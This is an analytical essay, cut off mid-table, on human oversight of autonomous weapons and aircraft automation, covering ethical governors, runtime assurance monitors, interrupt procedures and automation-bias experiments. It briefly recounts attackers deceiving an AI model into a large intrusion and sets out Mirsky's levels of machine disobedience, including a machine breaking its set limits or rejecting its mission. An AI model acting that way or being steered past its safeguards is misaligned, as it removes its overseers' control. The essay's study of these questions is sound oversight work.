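A planner could weaken the governor without overriding it. Changing the convoy's military necessity from 2 to 5 would allow high collateral damage, and lowering τ would let the drone attack targets identified with less certainty. The two-person rule covers overrides and changes to the long-term rules, but not these settings, which are part of ordinary mission planning. To keep the governor effective, a programme would have to log changes to them as carefully as overrides and have someone outside the unit review them.

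*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) warns that layers of computation, confidence scores and procedure can give leaders "moral insulation", so that violence feels technically authorised and nobody feels the decision was their own. Arkin's answer is the responsibility advisor, which makes a named person accept the mission before it starts. It is not known whether typing a name after a row of checkboxes makes people feel more or less responsible, but this would be fairly easy to test.

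### What to leave to a person

A policy check works well when the rule is fixed and the answer is measurable. It can compare the convoy's coordinates with the kill zone, or a bomb's damage radius with the distance to the hospital, faster and more consistently than a tired operator, and it can repeat the comparison until release.

A wisdom check covers considerations the rules leave out. The obligation to engage convoys may date from the night before, when the enemy was advancing, but this convoy may be retreating. An officer might want to follow it to its base, wait for the taxi to leave or spare a target that matters little. Programmers could write a rule for any of these once someone had thought of it, but an officer can recognize such considerations without having thought of them beforehand.

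Arkin's override lets a person stop an attack they think is unwise, even if the rules permit it, and rightly requires no justification. However, this is still veto mode, and the truth table includes no pause between the governor's permission and the shot. If the drone fires a second after the governor permits it, the operator won't have time to consider the taxi.

One solution is to let the policy check determine when a person must decide. The drone could attack on its own if the governor estimated no civilian harm, and switch to approval mode otherwise. For the convoy, the drone would show the operator the taxi, the recommended GBU-12 attack and the alternative with the Hellfires, and continue circling until it received an answer. This would focus the operator's limited time on difficult cases, but only those the sensors detected. If the camera missed the taxi, the governor would neither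 prohibit the attack nor refer it to the operator.

### Two designs from 2026

BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026) describes a system with a similar policy check. The British defence company divides the software for a team of drones into fast reflexes, tactical reasoning and longer-term planning. A separate "governance" layer checks every action these three parts propose against rules of engagement, human authorisation, safety policies and geofences (digital boundaries on a map). This layer is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same result, and the company stresses that it is not another AI making recommendations.

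In the company's example, the drones find a target, plan a route, choose which of them should strike and then stop, because a person must decide whether to attack. This is approval mode, in which human approval is one of the conditions the software checks. It is stricter than Arkin's governor, which does not require approval for each attack. But the company is describing its own approach and gives no test results. It also does not say how long the drones wait or whether anyone can override a refusal.

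It also leaves unresolved a conflict between human commands and the governance layer. The company includes obeying an urgent human command among the drones' near-instant reflexes, but says that the governance layer verifies every action before the drones carry it out. If an operator orders a drone to turn away and the only way out crosses a geofence, the drone must either delay obeying the command or cross the boundary.

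Burak Oktenli's proposal for the Modern War Institute is more specific about what happens when no reply comes. The system holds the action for a set time, then aborts it unless authority has arrived. The check for that authority sits outside the AI model, at the point where the action would take effect, and preferably relies on hardware that the model does not control. Oktenli supports this separation with a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. The attackers tricked a model into treating the operation as an authorised defensive exercise, and it did most of the work of breaking into about 30 organisations. An enemy who can mislead a model in this way may also be able to get it to bypass its own safeguards, but would find it much harder to get past a separate check by deception.

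| | Arkin's governor | BAE Systems | Oktenli |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the check covers | Laws of war, mission rules and estimated damage | Rules of engagement, human authorisation, safety policies and boundaries | Authority to take this action against this target |
| Human approval for each strike | Not needed after the operator accepts the mission | Needed in the company's example | Needed if the harm could be irreversible |
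| Default on silence | Fires if the rules permit and require it | Waits, for an unspecified time | Aborts when the hold ends |
| Reversing a refusal | Two people, if designers allow it at all | No procedure given | No procedure given |

Oktenli's system can act, hand the decision to a person, hold or abort. It hands over the decision when it rates its inputs as less trustworthy, or when the proposed action doesn't match its own assessment. An outside check like this also suits an army that buys software it cannot inspect, because the check can limit what the software does without access to its reasoning. But the check still depends on accurate information about the target. If the AI model labels a clinic as a warehouse and the check relies on that label, the check will require too low a level of authority.

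Designers must choose how long the hold lasts, and both short and long holds have drawbacks. At the earlier figure of 15 seconds per review, an operator who receives three requests at once would answer the last after 45 seconds. A 40-second hold would abort that strike before the operator had finished considering it. The munition could circle and send another request, so a single abort may do little harm. But an enemy who learned the rule could use decoys to flood the operator with requests, and real targets would escape while the operator worked through them. A longer hold would allow more reviews but use more fuel and give the target time to move.

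Oktenli's warning about steps that look permissible one at a time applies to Arkin's governor and, as far as the company describes it, to BAE's layer. If the drone attacked ten convoys in a day and killed one taxi driver each time, the governor would record ten cases of low collateral damage. Oktenli's stricter authority for critical targets would bring a person into each decision, but that person would still see them one by one. The software could detect the pattern if it kept a running total of expected civilian deaths and referred the next strike to a commander once the total reached a daily limit. The commander would have to set that limit before the first drone took off.

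## When a command conflicts with a safety check: the F-16's ground-collision system

An automatic safety check can overrule a person as well as software. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground, flies the jet to safety and then returns control. Unlike Arkin's ethical governor, Auto GCAS interrupts an action already under way.

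In 2016 the ground-collision system saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness. Shapiro recounts in *Point of Recovery* that a turn of more than 8 G drained the blood from the student's brain. His F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds. His instructor, in another jet, kept calling "Two recover" over the radio but could not operate the student's controls. Less than four seconds before impact, the F-16 rolled upright, climbed at 5 G and levelled off.

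### How Auto GCAS takes over and hands back

The system works in five steps:

1. It predicts the jet's path from GPS position and altitude.
2. It compares the path with a digital terrain map on board.
3. If a crash is likely, it prompts the pilot to avoid it.
4. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the jet upright and starts a 5-G climb.
5. Once the jet is on a safe path, it returns control to the pilot.

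This is a kind of veto mode. Approval mode would be useless here, since an unconscious pilot cannot approve anything.

The engineers ranked three requirements. The first is "do no harm", which means the system must not cause a loss of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or endanger either. The second is "do not interfere", which means pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation without the system taking over. The third is "prevent collisions", which is the system's purpose.

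The ranking settles conflicts in advance. If the only climb that would clear a ridge exceeded what the airframe can stand, the first requirement would rule it out, even though the jet would otherwise crash. That requirement comes first because the system runs on every flight and very few flights are heading for a crash. A fault that threw healthy jets out of control could kill more pilots than the system saves.

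The second requirement limits nuisance activations, in which the system takes over from a pilot who has the situation under control. The main safeguard is to wait until a crash is almost certain. How long the system can wait depends on the flight path. As a rough example, a jet flying at 250 metres a second and pulling out with a net acceleration of 40 metres per second squared follows a circle with a radius of 250²/40, or about 1,560 metres. Ignoring the time it takes to roll upright, it loses about 460 metres of height while pulling out of a 45-degree dive, but only 24 metres in a 10-degree dive. An alarm set at a fixed height of 460 metres would therefore go off on every low-level mission, while a system that predicts the path can wait much longer before interrupting the shallow dive. Waiting leaves little height to spare, however, and an error in the map or the jet's position could use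 it up.

The pilot can override the system, according to Defence Blog. The override should require a deliberate action, separate from the normal movement of the stick, because a pilot in trouble may push the stick the wrong way and cancel the recovery by mistake. In June 2020, an F-22 pilot in Alaska became disoriented and lost control before the system saved the jet, according to EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'*.

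### How well it has worked

The Air Force had a working version of the system in the early 1990s but halted the programme because of data about disoriented pilots flying into the ground. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the study he received left out flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it. Once the hours were added, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical faults. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot fatalities and 26% of aircraft losses.

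Testing ended in autumn 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If the tests were independent and typical of real flights, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560, at 95% confidence. That would be a poor rate for a system needed on every flight, but Auto GCAS usually takes over only when the aircraft would otherwise crash.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. The manufacturer's count is slightly higher, with 13 pilots and 12 F-16s listed in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The head of the company's Israeli branch repeated those figures on 2 December 2026, saying "at least" 13 pilots, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. EurAsian Times adds three F-22s to the count. In 2016 the Air Force expected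 the system to save ten lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service. It has already saved more lives than forecast, but fewer aircraft.

These figures include only successes. Judging whether the engineers set the trigger correctly would also require knowing how often the system took over unnecessarily and how many crashes it failed to prevent. Military buyers still seem convinced. The F-35 received the system in 2019, Israel is about to fit it to its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin installing it too.

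### Runtime assurance: passing or correcting a command

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor checks the commands of a controller that engineers cannot fully verify, and either passes or corrects them. The controller may be a neural network or, as in the F-16, a human pilot.

Let *x* be the machine's present state, *d* the command the controller wants to give and *u* the command that reaches the machine. *F*(*x*, *d*) is the state that *d* would lead to one step later. *S* is the set of states from which a verified backup command, *b*, can still prevent an accident. Under the switching rule, the monitor replaces any unsafe command with the backup:

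*u* = *d* if *F*(*x*, *d*) ∈ *S*, and *u* = *b* otherwise

A minimum-change filter instead looks for the safe command *v* that is closest to the one the controller wanted:

*u* = argmin (*v* − *d*)², over all *v* for which *F*(*x*, *v*) ∈ *S*

To illustrate the difference, suppose an uncrewed truck is driving at 10 metres a second straight towards a minefield 20 metres ahead. Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres a second every second, so it needs *s*²/10 metres to stop from a speed of *s* metres a second. The monitor checks once a second whether the truck would still have room to stop a second later.

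The truck's controller commands it to speed up by 2 metres a second. In the next second the truck would cover 11 metres, leaving 9, but at its new speed it would need 14.4 metres to stop, so the command fails the safety check. Under the switching rule, the truck brakes as hard as it can and, if it keeps braking, halts 10 metres from the minefield. The minimum-change filter lets the truck hold its speed, because after another 10 metres it will have 10 left and need exactly 10 to stop. If the command had been to slow down by 1 metre a second, both methods would have passed it unchanged.

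The filter interferes less with the controller but can use up the whole safety margin. If mud weakens the brakes so that they slow the truck by only 4 metres per second each second, the truck needs 12.5 metres to stop. It would end up 2.5 metres inside the minefield with the filter, but stop 7.5 metres short with the switching rule. Engineers who use a filter therefore need to add a margin for errors in their model.

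The Air Force Research Laboratory combines both methods in software for satellites. A 2005 experiment shows why a monitor is needed. A pre-programmed American spacecraft suffered a series of faults and collided with the satellite it was meant to approach. In *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, a neural network steers a simulated satellite around another to inspect it, while runtime assurance enforces 14 constraints at once, on motion, power, temperature and nearby objects. A filter enforces most of them using control barrier functions, which are formulas that stay at or above zero while the satellite is safe. For the truck, the formula could be the distance to the minefield minus the stopping distance. A switching monitor handles constraints that engineers cannot write in this form, such as those on fuel use.

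The researchers also found that neural-network controllers trained with a runtime assurance monitor learned to rely on it in risky situations, unless they were penalised each time it intervened. Pilots could develop the same habit if they came to treat Auto GCAS as a normal way to end a dive.

A satellite operator can set the limits that the monitor enforces and can override the neural network with scripted commands. Designers must decide whether the monitor should check the operator's commands too, since a wrongly set limit could then block the manoeuvre that would save the satellite, but without the check a typing mistake could steer the satellite into its neighbour.

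### An interrupt, step by step

An operator's interrupt raises further problems because the machine is already partway through an action. For example, an uncrewed helicopter might be lowering ammunition on a cable to a hilltop post when its operator orders it to deliver the load to a different one.

1. **Authenticate the order.** The helicopter checks that the order is recent and comes from someone with authority over it. As with the munitions described earlier, a stop order can pass a lighter test than a redirection.
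2. **Stop new actions.** The winch stops lowering the cable, and the software deletes the steps waiting in its queue, such as releasing the load.
3. **Reach a safe state.** The helicopter raises the load, climbs clear of the hill and hovers. It must not simply switch off its engine.
4. **Test the new command.** The software checks whether the helicopter can reach the other post from its present position, with its present load and fuel, without leaving its approved airspace.
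5. **Resume, replan or end.** If the route passes, the helicopter plans the new delivery. If the operator withdraws the order, it can resume the old one, but only after repeating the old checks. Otherwise it flies home.

The helicopter tests the new command only after reaching a safe state because the test takes time and its result depends on the helicopter's position. If the software tested the route while the load was descending, the load might reach the ground before the test finished. The exception is a machine with no time for two manoeuvres. For example, a jet about to hit a hill should turn directly towards a safe route instead of first climbing to a holding position.

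An immediate abort can be the most dangerous response. If a pilot wakes up halfway through an Auto GCAS recovery and cancels it while the jet is still descending, the jet will hit the ground. A robot arm that lets go as soon as it receives a stop command may drop an artillery shell on a soldier's foot. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), the description of each robot skill specifies whether and how the robot can undo it. The entry for grasping an object is "release and retract", which is fine for an empty box but not for a shell, so a safe state has to depend on the circumstances.

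### Five kinds of human authority

Qin and colleagues put all such controls in a separate software layer between a robot's planner and its motors. The layer can allow an action, modify it, deny it or pass it to a person. If the robot is working near people, for instance, the layer might allow a grasp but reduce its force and speed. During the action, the layer monitors it and can pause, stop or undo it, or hand over control.

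They offer five modes of human authority. The last column follows from their definitions.

| Mode | What the person can do | If the person is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval required | Approve an action before it starts | The action does not start |
| Approval on escalation | Approve high-risk actions | Routine actions go ahead, and high-risk ones wait |
| Interrupt enabled | Pause or stop an action at any time | The action continues |
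| Takeover enabled | Control the machine directly | The machine keeps control |
| Review only | Inspect the record afterwards | The action is already over |

A review-only mode gives the operator no override, although a buyer who hears that a system has "human review" might assume it does. The other modes can be combined, so a drone could need approval for each strike and also let the operator interrupt it until just before impact.

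The team tested its layer in a simulation of a robot arm on a mobile base, with 1,000 trials for each method. In half the trials, the robot's planner proposed something unauthorised, such as entering a forbidden zone. In the other half, something went wrong after a permitted action had begun. The arm might use too much force, for example, or a person might come too close. These are the results for four of the six methods:

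| Method | Unauthorised actions blocked | Later violations detected | Unsafe actions that continued | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| Two-stage check before acting | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Separate layer with monitoring | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

The comparison in the bottom two rows shows that even an excellent check before the action may do nothing about a person who walks in afterwards.

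The 61.3% detection rate is much weaker evidence than it looks, because it roughly matches the average probability of detection that the researchers chose. They set the simulated monitor to detect each violation with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the environment, with an average of 0.6. When they varied this probability from 0 to 1, detection rose from 0% to 96.4%. Even with the probability set to zero, only 79.6% of unsafe actions continued, compared with 100% for the methods without monitoring, so the monitor cannot account for all of the improvement.

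The layer detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close. By design, the monitor uses this signal in only one of the four simulated environments, where robots and people are expected to share a space. The detection probability there seems to be 0.9, so one would expect about 0.25 × 0.9 = 22.5% overall. The more worrying case is a person who turns up where the planners expected nobody, which is common in war.

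In a separate test of human override, the layer blocked every high-risk action that lacked approval, but blocked none when the researchers removed the override interface. They generated the approvals at random, with no people involved, so the test shows that the approval check works but not whether an operator would use it well. The checks took less than a microsecond, and on a real robot the messages between programs would add perhaps 100 to 500 microseconds per call, in which time an F-16 flying at 250 metres a second would travel at most 12.5 centimetres. Nearly all the delay in any override that involves a person will therefore come from waiting for the person to respond.

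If the layer crashes, it halts all actions. Qin and colleagues accept that this could cause failures when time is short. Halting suits a robot arm bolted to a trolley but not a jet, which cannot stop in mid-air.

### When the operator and the check disagree

An operator can confirm, abandon, redirect or say nothing, and the policy check can pass or fail, which gives eight cases. The check has to test something different for each of the operator's four options, such as whether there is a safe way out when the operator abandons an attack, or whether the new action is safe when the operator redirects.

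| Operator's response | What the check tests | Check passes | Check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | The chosen action | Act, and keep monitoring | Hold, and show which rule failed |
| Abandon | The way out | Stop by the way the operator ordered | Cancel the attack anyway, and find another way out |
| Redirect | The new action | Drop the old action and start the new one | Drop the old action, go to a safe state and report |
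| Silence | The chosen action and the present course | Wait in approval mode, act in veto mode | Do not act, and correct the course if it is dangerous |

If the operator confirms an action and it passes the safety check, it can go ahead, but monitoring has to continue because both the approval and the check can go out of date. If the action fails the check, the machine should hold even though the operator approved it. The operator may not have seen what the check detected, and a check that any approval can override only provides a warning. The check can also be wrong, so the display should name the failed rule and the fact behind it so that the operator can correct a false label.

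An order to abandon should always cancel the attack, because there is no good reason for a policy check to force a strike the operator no longer wants. But the machine must still move somewhere, and the check may reject the route. The BAE Systems design left open what a drone should do if its only way out crosses a digital boundary. The drone can make its weapon safe at once, without any check, and then look for a route that stays inside the boundary. If there isn't one, it needs a ranking like that of Auto GCAS, so that avoiding a collision comes before staying inside the boundary. A boundary that protects an airliner's route would have to rank much higher than one that marks the next unit's area.

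A redirection needs a new check because the old one covered a different action. In the earlier example, the truck could safely hold 10 metres a second with the minefield 20 metres ahead. If the operator sends it down another track where the mines begin after 15 metres, the same speed is unsafe, because a second later the truck would have 5 metres left and need 10 to stop. It has to brake before it takes the new track. For a weapon, the new target also needs its own approval. If the new action fails the check, the machine should not return to the old one, because the operator has cancelled it.

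The mode decides the outcome only in the silence row. If the action passes the safety check, the right mode depends, as before, on whether the machine can safely wait. If the action fails, neither mode permits it. But if the present course is itself dangerous, as it was for the unconscious student, the machine has to correct it without a command and then give control back.

### Whether a machine should refuse an order

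Auto GCAS takes control when a pilot doesn't respond. The problem is harder when a pilot or operator is awake and gives a harmful order. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that machines should sometimes refuse, as a guide dog refuses to walk its owner into the path of a car. In the five-step model she developed with Peter Stone, the machine keeps a standing goal, such as the owner's safety, interprets the immediate order, and works out the plan behind it. It then checks whether the plan fits both the standing goal and the goal of the order. If not, it mediates by asking a question, proposing an alternative or, if necessary, overriding the order.

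If an operator orders the uncrewed truck forward and its camera shows a wounded soldier lying on the track, the truck should stop and suggest a way round. A machine should also check the whole plan as well as the immediate order. For example, a guide robot might be able to make the next turn safely but detect that the route leads to a crossing its owner can't manage, and suggest another route. This kind of refusal preserves the person's goal and gives them time to answer.

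Mirsky's scale of disobedience rises with the machine's autonomy. At level 2, a machine ignores an unsafe order. At level 3, it takes control for a limited time, which is close to what Auto GCAS does. At level 4, it breaks the limits people have set for it. In her example, a warehouse robot leaves its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. At level 5, the machine rejects its whole mission.

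The first two of these levels are easy to defend for a military machine, provided that a refusal leads to a safe state. Level 4 is far more dangerous in a weapon. A drone that left its approved area because its software considered a target important enough would be disobeying in exactly the way its commander set the limit to prevent. A sensible design would let a weapon refuse to start an attack but never let it refuse to stop one. (Whether a machine that pursues a goal has any reason to accept being stopped is a separate problem.)

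Even a refusal to attack has drawbacks. An enemy who learns what makes a drone refuse can create those conditions, for example by parking a vehicle marked with a red cross beside every gun. The operator may also know something the sensors can't detect, such as whether a village on the map is empty. And if software makes the final decision, it is harder to hold anyone responsible for the result, whereas an operator who overrules a refusal can be asked to explain why. These are good reasons to give people a way to overrule a refusal, though not necessarily a quick one.

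The Boeing 737 MAX is the standard example of the danger of automation that works against its crew. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the nose down if the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the airflow. On Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in 2019, the software acted on a false reading of that angle and pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. The pilots could not regain control, and both aircraft crashed. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* describes this as a tug-of-war that the designers had not equipped the system to detect or resolve.

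MCAS and Auto GCAS both move an aircraft's nose without first getting the pilot's approval. The most important difference between them is what happens when the software is wrong, so MCAS's failures are not a reason to rule out all such systems. If Auto GCAS takes over by mistake, the jet makes an unnecessary climb, which may ruin an attack or expose the pilot to enemy radar but usually leaves time to recover. When MCAS was wrong, it pointed the aircraft at the ground. Auto GCAS also differs in making one short manoeuvre and then returning control to the pilot. Its climb can still be dangerous if another aircraft is directly above, which is one reason the Air Force Research Laboratory has combined it with a system for avoiding mid-air collisions.

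Software that gives way whenever the pilot pulls firmly against it might have helped the two airliners, but it could have killed a disoriented fighter pilot who was pulling the wrong way. Control movements alone don't show whether a pilot is fighting a faulty sensor or has lost track of which way is up. The software needs a second, independent measurement, and the pilot needs an override that works at once but is hard to press by accident. If the measurements disagree and the pilot hasn't used the override, the software should choose the manoeuvre that would be easier to survive if it is wrong, which is usually a climb when the aircraft is close to the ground.

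## Whether operators catch a machine's mistakes: experiments on approval and veto

An override helps only if the operator realises that the machine is wrong. Researchers test this by giving people a simulated task, having the automation make a mistake and counting how often people step in to stop it. Most of these experiments were small, and few of the participants were serving soldiers. Even so, the results are a good reason to doubt that an operator with a working stop button will catch most errors.

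Automation bias takes two forms. An operator who acts on wrong guidance makes an error of commission, and one who fails to act because the machine raised no alarm makes an error of omission. The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, is rejecting advice one has good reason to trust. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it. A design that makes operators more suspicious of the machine could prevent some wrong strikes but cause others like this one.

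### Approving without checking

Approval mode depends on the operator checking each proposal before approving it. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. The pilots flew eight descent scenarios while responding to instructions from air traffic control, and each scenario contained a different conflict. In some scenarios the instruction contained incompatible goals, and in others the automation carried out the instruction incorrectly.

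The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They were particularly poor at spotting errors in how the automation carried out an instruction, and missed these most often when it did more than they expected.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains how operators can miss a machine's mistakes. Pilots of highly automated aircraft check particular readings to confirm that the system is doing what they expect, and no longer scan all their instruments in turn. On some aircraft, changing the landing runway also makes the flight computer delete the altitude limits for the descent. A pilot who checks only the runway will see the right one and miss the deletion. A drone operator could make the same mistake if a command to change the target also deleted a no-strike area from the mission.

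Operators can also miss an error when they look in the right place. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error. The page was cluttered with numbers that looked alike.

Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots who trusted air traffic control highly were worse at detecting conflicts, but low trust in the automation was also linked to poor detection. Perhaps pilots who distrust a system learn less about how it behaves, though this is only a guess. Warning operators to distrust the machine is therefore unlikely to be enough.

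Operators of armed drones have made similar mistakes in simulations. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews an experiment by Dunlap and colleagues in which drones proposed targets and routes. The drones operated in approval mode, and the operator could accept a plan, reject it or submit another. But the operators got into the habit of "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and the drones killed more non-targets at the higher levels of automation.

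Errors are harder to catch when a system is usually correct. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better software can still be safer overall. In an invented example, an improvement cuts a system's wrong proposals from 100 in 1,000 to 10, while the share its operator misses rises from 30% to 60%. The number that get through falls from 30 to 6. However, the operator has become a much weaker safeguard and would be poorly prepared if an enemy found a way to make the software fail more often.

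### Approval compared with veto

Experiments that directly compare approval with veto do not settle which catches more mistakes. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had operators supervise up to four simulated drones. According to a review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, approval mode gave the best performance and situational awareness and the most trust. The review treats a 2004 study by Ruff's team as support for the same conclusion, but Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, report that the 2004 study found no difference. Because the two accounts conflict despite having two researchers in common, it is safer to attribute the advantage only to the 2002 study.

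Cummings and Mitchell ran their own experiment, in which one person supervised four drones attacking enemy air defences. The 12 participants were a mixture of students, reserve officer trainees and active-duty personnel. Each worked with one of four decision aids, so there were only three people per group:

- A table of text listed each drone's targets, deadlines and next action.
- A coloured timeline presented the same information as a chart.
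- A timeline with advice also predicted when the operator would be overloaded and suggested postponing an attack.
- In the veto version, the drones armed and fired by themselves once preset conditions were met, and the operator had up to 30 seconds to veto each step.

During the mission, commanders sometimes removed a target from the list and announced this in a chat window. Drones wrongly destroyed a cancelled target seven times in busy sessions, which had 13 unexpected events, and once in quieter sessions, which had seven such events. A busy session nominally had three chances for this error and a quiet one had two, so the rates were very roughly 7 in 36 (19%) and 1 in 24 (4%). The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because a drone that never reached a cancelled target could not attack it.

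Cummings and Mitchell also see evidence of automation bias in the veto group, which destroyed more wrong targets than the two timeline groups. This evidence is weak because the difference was not statistically significant, and participants with the plain table, who had to arm and fire every weapon themselves, also made more of these errors than the timeline groups. The effect of workload is better supported, since it was statistically significant.

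In this experiment, the veto group seemed to understand current events best, probably because its members had less to do and more time to read their screens. They were no better than the others at predicting what would happen next. An operator can apparently know what is going on and still fail to compare the next shot with the latest target list, although loss of awareness is the usual explanation for poor supervision. The U.S. Air Force lists it among the main problems that four decades of automation research have identified.

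The group with the advice had the setup closest to approval mode and performed worst in busy sessions. Its members kept asking to postpone attacks to avoid the overload the software predicted, and making these requests added to their work. Predictions for the next five minutes were much more reliable than those for 10 or 15 minutes ahead, but the display highlighted them all the same way, and busy operators treated them as equally likely. The poor result may therefore reflect a badly designed forecast more than any weakness of approval mode.

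Tomahawk missiles were given a link that lets operators change their targets in flight. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain asked 64 engineering students to choose which missile to redirect to a new target, using a printed table of missile data. One version had only the data, and another added icons marking the computer's suggestions. They concluded that more automation did not necessarily improve performance and could cause automation bias, so they kept automation to a minimum for this decision.

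They had no objection to letting a computer list the missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead, which would be tedious to do by hand for a strike of up to 128 missiles. They objected to letting it pick the best one, since the operator might have information the computer lacked, such as an intelligence warning that another target was about to appear. The argument is sound, but results from students with 90 minutes of training and a sheet of paper are weak evidence of how a trained crew would behave. The U.S. Air Force reports a similar but broader pattern, in which people with decision aids take longer to decide and often do not decide more accurately.

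### Advice from an AI

In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Half of the advisers were described as extensively tested and trained, and the rest as "still undergoing testing". The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

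Participants changed their answers more often when the adviser had supposedly been well tested. Automation bias also showed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. In a separate experiment, Holbrook and colleagues found that people changed a simulated decision to kill after an AI disagreed with them, even though its advice was random.

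Kahn and colleagues repeated the survey experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often (14% against 23% in the study's summary tables, and 6.5% against 11.6% in its main comparison). The cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch for a well-tested adviser (8.5%) as for one still in testing (4.6%), but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. In the comparison group, neither the type of adviser nor its testing made a significant difference.

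The researchers conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias and that military education may help. This is the best recent evidence on people who are likely to use such systems in war, and it weakens the assumption that soldiers will defer to a machine. But the cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in the practice rounds. The public identified 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their answer. The cadets' advantage might come from their education in AI, greater skill with aircraft shapes or more effort, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. The two groups also took the survey three years apart.

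In this experiment, the well-tested advisers were right no more often than the others. The cadets' preference for them is still reasonable, since testing is usually a good sign. A contractor's claim of extensive testing could mislead a careful operator in the same way.

Automation bias is hard to measure because changing one's mind is often the right thing to do. Take a cadet who is right 77% of the time. If the AI's advice is random, the cadet's own answer is still right 77% of the time when the two disagree, so switching would be a mistake in most cases. If the AI is right 95% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the cadet, the chance that the cadet is right in a disagreement becomes:

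(0.77 × 0.05) / (0.77 × 0.05 + 0.23 × 0.95) ≈ 15%

The cadet should then switch unless there is a specific reason not to. An operator therefore needs to know how accurate the system is in present conditions, and this may differ from its accuracy in tests.

For this reason, the researchers counted errors as automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of 1,592 trials. That total is about what one would expect if it includes every easy round with AI advice, right or wrong. If it does, and if half the advice was wrong, they followed about 18% of the wrong advice.

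In the harder rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so participants could not confirm the answer for themselves. Many real operators are in this position. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado checked the computer's label against an IFF result that the computer had already used. Attention and training do little to help an operator who has no independent evidence.

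### Noticing a mistake and stopping it

Failing to detect an error and failing to act on it can look identical in an accident report, because the machine continues in both cases. Two crashes that Olson describes show the difference. In January 1992 the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg tried to set a descent angle of 3.0 degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode, in which the entry set a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute. The crew apparently did not notice, and the aircraft hit the ground miles short of the runway.

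At Nagoya in 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. The autopilot tried to climb while the pilots tried to land. They could tell that the aircraft was hard to control but could not work out why, and the design at that time did not let them overpower the autopilot with the control stick. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. A clearer display of the active mode might have helped both crews, but an autopilot that gave way to the stick would have helped only the crew at Nagoya.

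Operators in veto mode also have to decide when to step in, with little evidence at first that the machine is wrong and little time later to stop it. Dekker and Woods studied this dilemma in air traffic control in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. Their participants were controllers, pilots and dispatchers working with the rules of a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own paths more freely and the controller would manage only the exceptions.

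Doubt alone can justify abandoning an attack, but an operator needs a better alternative to redirect it. If a console offers only "approve" and "edit plan", an operator who detects an error but has no better plan could therefore leave it uncorrected.

### What an imperfect operator prevents and costs

In a hypothetical example, a system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are wrong. An operator who rejects 60% of the wrong proposals and 5% of the sound ones stops 12 errors and lets 8 through, but also blocks 49 of the 980 sound actions.

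The 60% reflects both how often the operator notices an error and how often they then stop it in time. The operator might notice 15 of the 20 errors but stop only 12 before the point of no return. In that case, a better display could help with the five that went unnoticed, and a faster abort command could help with the three that were noticed but not stopped in time.

If the operator fails to answer a random 100 of the 1,000, the totals depend on the mode:

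| Arrangement | Wrong actions carried out | Sound actions lost |
|---|---|---|
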